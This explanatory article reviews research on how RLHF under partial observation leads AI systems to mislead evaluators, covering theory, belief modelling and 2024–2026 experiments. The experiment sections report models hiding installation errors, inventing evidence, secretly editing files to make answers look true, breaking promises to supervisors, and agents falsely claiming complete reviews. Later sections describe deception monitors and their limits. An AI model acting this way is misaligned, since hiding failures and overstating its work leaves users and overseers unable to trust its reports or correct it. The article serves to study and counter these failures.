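| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | With the belief modelled | True best policy |
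|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install with honest logging |
| CUDA, 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Install with honest logging | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.9 | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.1 | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the evaluator's belief restored the best policy in three of the four settings, but the theory guarantees this only for the two NumPy settings. Both CUDA settings have the ambiguity described above, and the paper attributes the success in one of them to luck. Ten training runs all produced the same policy, so the luck was that this procedure happened to reach a compatible return that gives the best policy.

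The method corrects the learned reward, but the evaluator remains as mistaken as before. In the second CUDA setting, the agent correctly stops after installing the drivers and gets a true return of 1, but the evaluator still suspects a hidden failure and rates the result 5.4 points too low.

Modelling the evaluator's belief can give worse results than standard RLHF. In another of the paper's examples, actions a and b look the same and are equally good, while action c looks different and is better. Let a and b be worth 0 and c be worth 1. Standard RLHF values all three correctly and picks c. But if the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a return function that gives 5 to a, −5 to b and 1 to c is also feedback-compatible, and maximising it leads to a. A learning method therefore needs a rule for choosing among compatible return functions, or for acting cautiously when they favour different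 actions. Lang and colleagues leave finding such a rule to future work.

### When the model of belief is slightly wrong

Nobody will ever know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 of the paper covers small errors, provided that the ambiguity is zero. Suppose the developers' table differs from the true one by at most ρ, measured by a standard matrix norm, and they choose the return function whose predicted values come closest to the evaluator's. For sufficiently small ρ,

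‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q.

Here ‖G‖ is the length of the return function as a vector, and Q is a number that depends on B and on which returns are possible. Halving the bound on the error in B halves the bound on the error in the return. The same bound applies to the average return of every policy. But Q can be large when a big change in the return would barely alter the evaluator's judgements.

The method is fragile when the evaluator gives little weight to the outcome whose value the developers are trying to infer. In the NumPy example, the true trust was 0.1, and the developers divided 0.5 by 0.1 to get 5. If they had assumed a trust of 0.2, they would have got 2.5, and verbose logging would again have looked best. By this calculation, the method selects the wrong policy once the assumed trust exceeds 0.125. If the true trust is 0.9 instead, the silent log is worth 4.5 more than stopping,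 and every assumed trust above zero leads to the best policy.

### From sequences to features

Since nobody could write down B for a realistic task, Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. Each sequence has an actual strength for every feature, and each observation has a strength that the evaluator believes it to have. Every feature carries a fixed reward. Then

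true return = sum of (actual strength × reward) over all features,

evaluator's value = sum of (believed strength × reward) over all features.

In their terms, a human belief model consists of the list of features, their actual and believed strengths, and the set of rewards the developers consider possible. The 2024 model is a special case in which the features are single steps in the environment. The new version also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for them.

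In one example, the features of a piece of code are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. An evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the feedback does not constrain the reward for vulnerabilities at all. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

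Suppose we add a fifth piece of code that is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −10, the evaluator gives the new code −8 and gives 2 to the code whose vulnerability they missed. Since the developers know what the evaluator believed about each, they can attribute the difference of −10 to the vulnerability and correct the misjudged code's score from 2 to −8.

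Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if every change to the feature rewards that leaves the evaluator's values the same also leaves the true returns the same. The ambiguity is then zero. A belief model is complete whenever the actual feature strengths of every sequence are a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator believes in for various observations. The evaluator may therefore misjudge many cases, but must sometimes recognise each kind of problem. If the evaluator always misses a type of flaw, only prior knowledge about its reward can resolve the remaining ambiguity.

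### Replacing the exact model

The developers would still need to know which features people use and how people perceive them. A correct belief model is also useful only if it is easier to obtain than the return. For example, one could define a single feature called "goodness" whose strength equals the return, but specifying that model would require already knowing the return.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement with a condition they call covering. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and evaluator's values that the other allows. A covering model may be more flexible than the true one, and its ambiguity is at least as large. But if the covering model is complete, any rewards in it that fit the feedback give the true return. The developers therefore don't have to identify the features people actually use. It is enough that some fixed linear formula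 would convert the covering model's features into the human ones, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believed.

They suggest that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, could supply such features. Inside these networks, an input becomes a long list of numbers called activations. Research with sparse autoencoders, which convert activations into features that people can interpret, suggests that simple linear formulas can extract many human concepts. The proposal has two steps:

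1. Give the network what the evaluator saw, and fit one reward weight per activation so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's feedback.
2. Give the network the complete record of what happened, and apply the same weights to calculate the return.

In the first step, the activations have to reflect what the evaluator believed. A network that detects a flaw the evaluator missed would link the evaluator's praise to the flaw. If missing information is the evaluator's only limitation, withholding the same information from the network may be enough. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the feedback.

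If the network also understands more than the evaluator, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A network can imitate a person's answers while its activations still represent what the person would miss. In some experiments, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false.

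Comparisons add a further difficulty because they determine the evaluator's values only up to a constant. In the feature model, that constant is certain to be harmless only if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every sequence and every observation, and activations generally do not. The paper is theoretical, so experiments are still needed to determine how much this matters and whether the proposal works at all.

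Lang and colleagues also consider letting the evaluator question the AI system about whatever affects the reward. If the answers were reliable, the evaluator would have close to full observation, and the developers might no longer need a model of human belief. Getting reliable answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. Latent knowledge is information a system has about the world that its outputs may not reveal. The developers would then have to understand the system's beliefs instead of the evaluator's, and translate its concepts into human ones. The covering approach requires such a translation to exist, but nobody has to find it.

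## Evidence from language models, 2024 to 2026

When a language-model agent answers a research question or writes software, the state includes every web page it opened, every command it ran and every file it changed. The observation is whatever the rater reads, which may be only the final answer. A reward model fitted to the rater's choices learns how results look to someone who has read only that much. Lang and colleagues gave the everyday example of ChatGPT, whose users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages used to produce them. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback.

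Lang and colleagues assumed that observations depend only on the environment, and set aside systems that tell people how the work went, as the agent does here. One can treat the agent's report as part of the state, like a log file, but then the agent writes much of the evidence about itself.

Raters can misjudge an answer because the relevant facts are hidden, or because they lack the time or skill to check them. The 2024 theorems address hidden facts. One could stretch them to cover lack of time by treating an unread page as an unseen one, but the remedies differ, because showing raters more material helps when facts are hidden and can make a shortage of time worse.

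### Approval without correctness

The main early experiment put its human evaluators under time pressure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, paid more for correct judgements, and did not tell evaluators which model had produced an answer.

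For question answering, the researchers trained one version against a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They used only two tests because people in a pilot study had written an average of just 2.4 simple tests per program.

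| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result.

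The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. One program from the RLHF-trained programming model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer code made the mistake easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, based on the correct answer or the full set of tests. Evaluators judged 160 questions chosen at random from the original 250. Correctness improved, and false positives rose far less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead more because of the flawed rewards than because of reinforcement learning itself.

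### False positives and false negatives

In a blog post about the 2024 theory, Lang connected it to these error rates. Give a correct answer a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the evaluator's approval count as 1 and rejection as 0. The overestimation error is then 1 exactly when the evaluator approves a wrong answer, and the underestimation error is 1 when the evaluator rejects a right one. The identity behind the 2024 theorem becomes

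approval rate − share correct = share of false positives − share of false negatives,

where all four are shares of all answers. If training raises approval but not correctness, false positives must rise, false negatives must fall, or both. Wen and colleagues found the rise in false positives. Lang noted that they did not show a fall in false negatives, and expected one to appear in a study with more models and tasks.

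The published figures allow a rough check, because the error rate is the sum of the two shares on the right. If correctness had stayed constant, the share of false negatives would have changed by half the difference between the rise in errors and the rise in approval. It would have risen by 4.8 points with the judgements of arguments, fallen by 1.0 point with the Arena votes, and hardly changed in programming. These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires only one of the two changes, but they give little support to Lang's expectation.

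### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original study's code and found that the question-answering reward models scored arguments about a passage without receiving the passage itself. The model in training was given only the opening, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

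The critics then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They tested only the Chatbot Arena set-up and did not repeat the human study.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but the choice of model or prompt must matter too. In their control run, they removed the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Their test is also stricter than the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require true performance to fall.

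The problems with the programming result are less serious. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real judges cannot check a long article in limited time. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. But their paper had presented the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning these choices.

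The criticism weakens the experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. It also makes the question-answering half a better illustration of hidden facts, since a reward model without the story can only reward how an argument sounds. The experiment still doesn't fully match the theory, because Lang and colleagues assume that the AI system observes everything, and here the model usually lacked the story too. If it could not work out the right answer, it could raise its score only through persuasion.

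### Learning what the grader wants

An earlier experiment, from 2024, is closer in structure to the theory. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and others trained a model in environments with exploitable rewards. In the case that Lang describes, the model received a high reward if it gave the answer the user wanted and also edited a file, out of the user's sight, to make that answer appear true. Reinforcement learning then encouraged the behaviour. The result shows that training can reinforce a hidden edit that earns a higher reward, but because the researchers designed the reward to be exploitable, it doesn't show how often ordinary training rewards such edits.

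In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study of what models learn about graders in general. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded one style of code, and users or company leaders who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, their beliefs about the grader are influencing their behaviour.

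Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders.

The researchers also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the difference came mainly from the documents about rewarding honesty.

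The documents changed the grader's preferences but not what it could observe, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of partial observation. It is relevant to whether the system has any beliefs about the evaluator's preferences, which the 2024 theory leaves open. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might also exploit a blind spot it never encountered in training, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

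### What agents report about their work

Coding agents now provide direct evidence that an account of an activity can differ from the activity itself. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. The prompt asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review, and nothing in it encouraged lying. The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

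In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so a user who trusted their reports would have overestimated how well the agents had checked for defects.

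Studies of real use describe similar cases. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstatements of success. In one database task, two tests passed and the agent said everything was complete, but its code sometimes exited before creating the required indexes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines failures that users reported online, 10.3% of which involved agents misreporting their own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Both percentages are shares of known problems, so they don't measure how often agents misreport.

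These studies document misleading reports but don't show that training on partial observations caused them, because they examine finished models and don't compare versions trained with and without access to the full record. The reports could plausibly result from deceptive inflation or from a simple failure to keep track of what the agent has read.

### User ratings and long answers

The problem seems likely to arise in training on users' ratings, because users often see less than paid annotators and rarely check answers carefully. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings often come from anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison. Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from the usual training on annotators' judgements, for which they consider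 the evidence much weaker.

There is even less evidence of overjustification in language models. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others in which a model trained on Stack Exchange votes produced longer but worse answers. This resembles an agent that spends too much effort showing its work. But overjustification also requires that the evaluator stops underrating good work, so if the extra length instead makes a weak answer look strong, the failure is inflation.

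The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward is a closer parallel to overjustification. The reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so the model did not learn to explain its choices well. Evaluators often marked themselves unsure and therefore withheld approval from some correct answers. Training for approval would favour better explanations but might reduce accuracy. Wen and colleagues did not measure such a reduction, so the parallel remains an analogy.

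### Giving evaluators more evidence

The most direct remedy is to show the evaluator more of what happened. The full-story experiment by Chandna and colleagues is encouraging, but they gave the story to both the reward model and the model being trained, so the better-informed reward may not account for all of the improvement. Complete records also take time to read, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators made many mistakes even though they could consult the entire passage or program.

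Another option, used by Li and colleagues, is to train a second model as a monitor that sees everything the agent did and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A separate verifier model checks the critique. If the verifier confirms it, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty. Deception doesn't benefit the agent if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's error.

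The proof allows the verifier to make some mistakes. The monitor scores c for a correct critique, 0 for a correct report that nothing is wrong, and −c for anything else, so the scores of a right and a wrong verdict on the same behaviour differ by at least c. If the verifier's expected score is less than c/2 away from the correct score in every case, a right verdict still has a higher expected score than a wrong one, and a large enough penalty still deters the agent.

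In tests with small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

*RLHS* proposes simulating what happens after an interaction and collecting feedback once the evaluator has seen the consequences. In the CUDA example, a user who tries to run a program on the graphics card will discover that the installation failed. Hindsight helps only if the consequences appear in time and the evaluator can see them, and a simulation may get them wrong. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward suggest how much reliable knowledge of outcomes could help, but that training used answer keys and complete test suites, which most tasks lack.

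Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full observation with many cheap partial ones, and point to work by Mallen and Belrose (2024) on this trade-off. A calculation from the CUDA example shows that simple averaging may not be cheap. With even odds of success and a suspicion of 0.5, hiding errors looks 1 point better than honest logging but is really 0.5 points worse. Suppose the developers score a random share a of episodes from the full record and the rest from the log. Hiding then has an average advantage of

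(1 − a) × 1 − a × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5a.

Honest logging scores higher than hiding failures only if the developers fully evaluate more than two thirds of the episodes. An extra penalty for concealment would lower that threshold. If they fully evaluate 10% of episodes, hiding scores 0.85 points more on average. Half the attempts fail, so the developers would discover a hidden failure in 5% of episodes, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.85 / 0.05 = 17 points.

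### AI graders with a partial view

An AI grader can read a 5,000-token story in seconds and may know more about programming than a hired student, so it can reduce errors caused by too little time or skill. But if it reads only the final answer, it has to guess the same hidden facts as a person would. The proof of the 2024 theorem uses only the fact that training maximises apparent return, so it also applies to an automated grader that scores each sequence on what it can see.

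Wen and colleagues' programming reward was an automatic check that ran only two tests, and the model learned to pass it with little improvement in correctness. Their reward models for question answering were AI graders that had less information than the human evaluators because they were not given the passage.

The grader's access to evidence also mattered in the study of file reviews. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the agents' reports were misleading. They gave it a list of the files each agent had and had not opened, computed from the record of the agents' actions, but not the record itself. It could not have identified which claims of a complete review were false from the reports alone.
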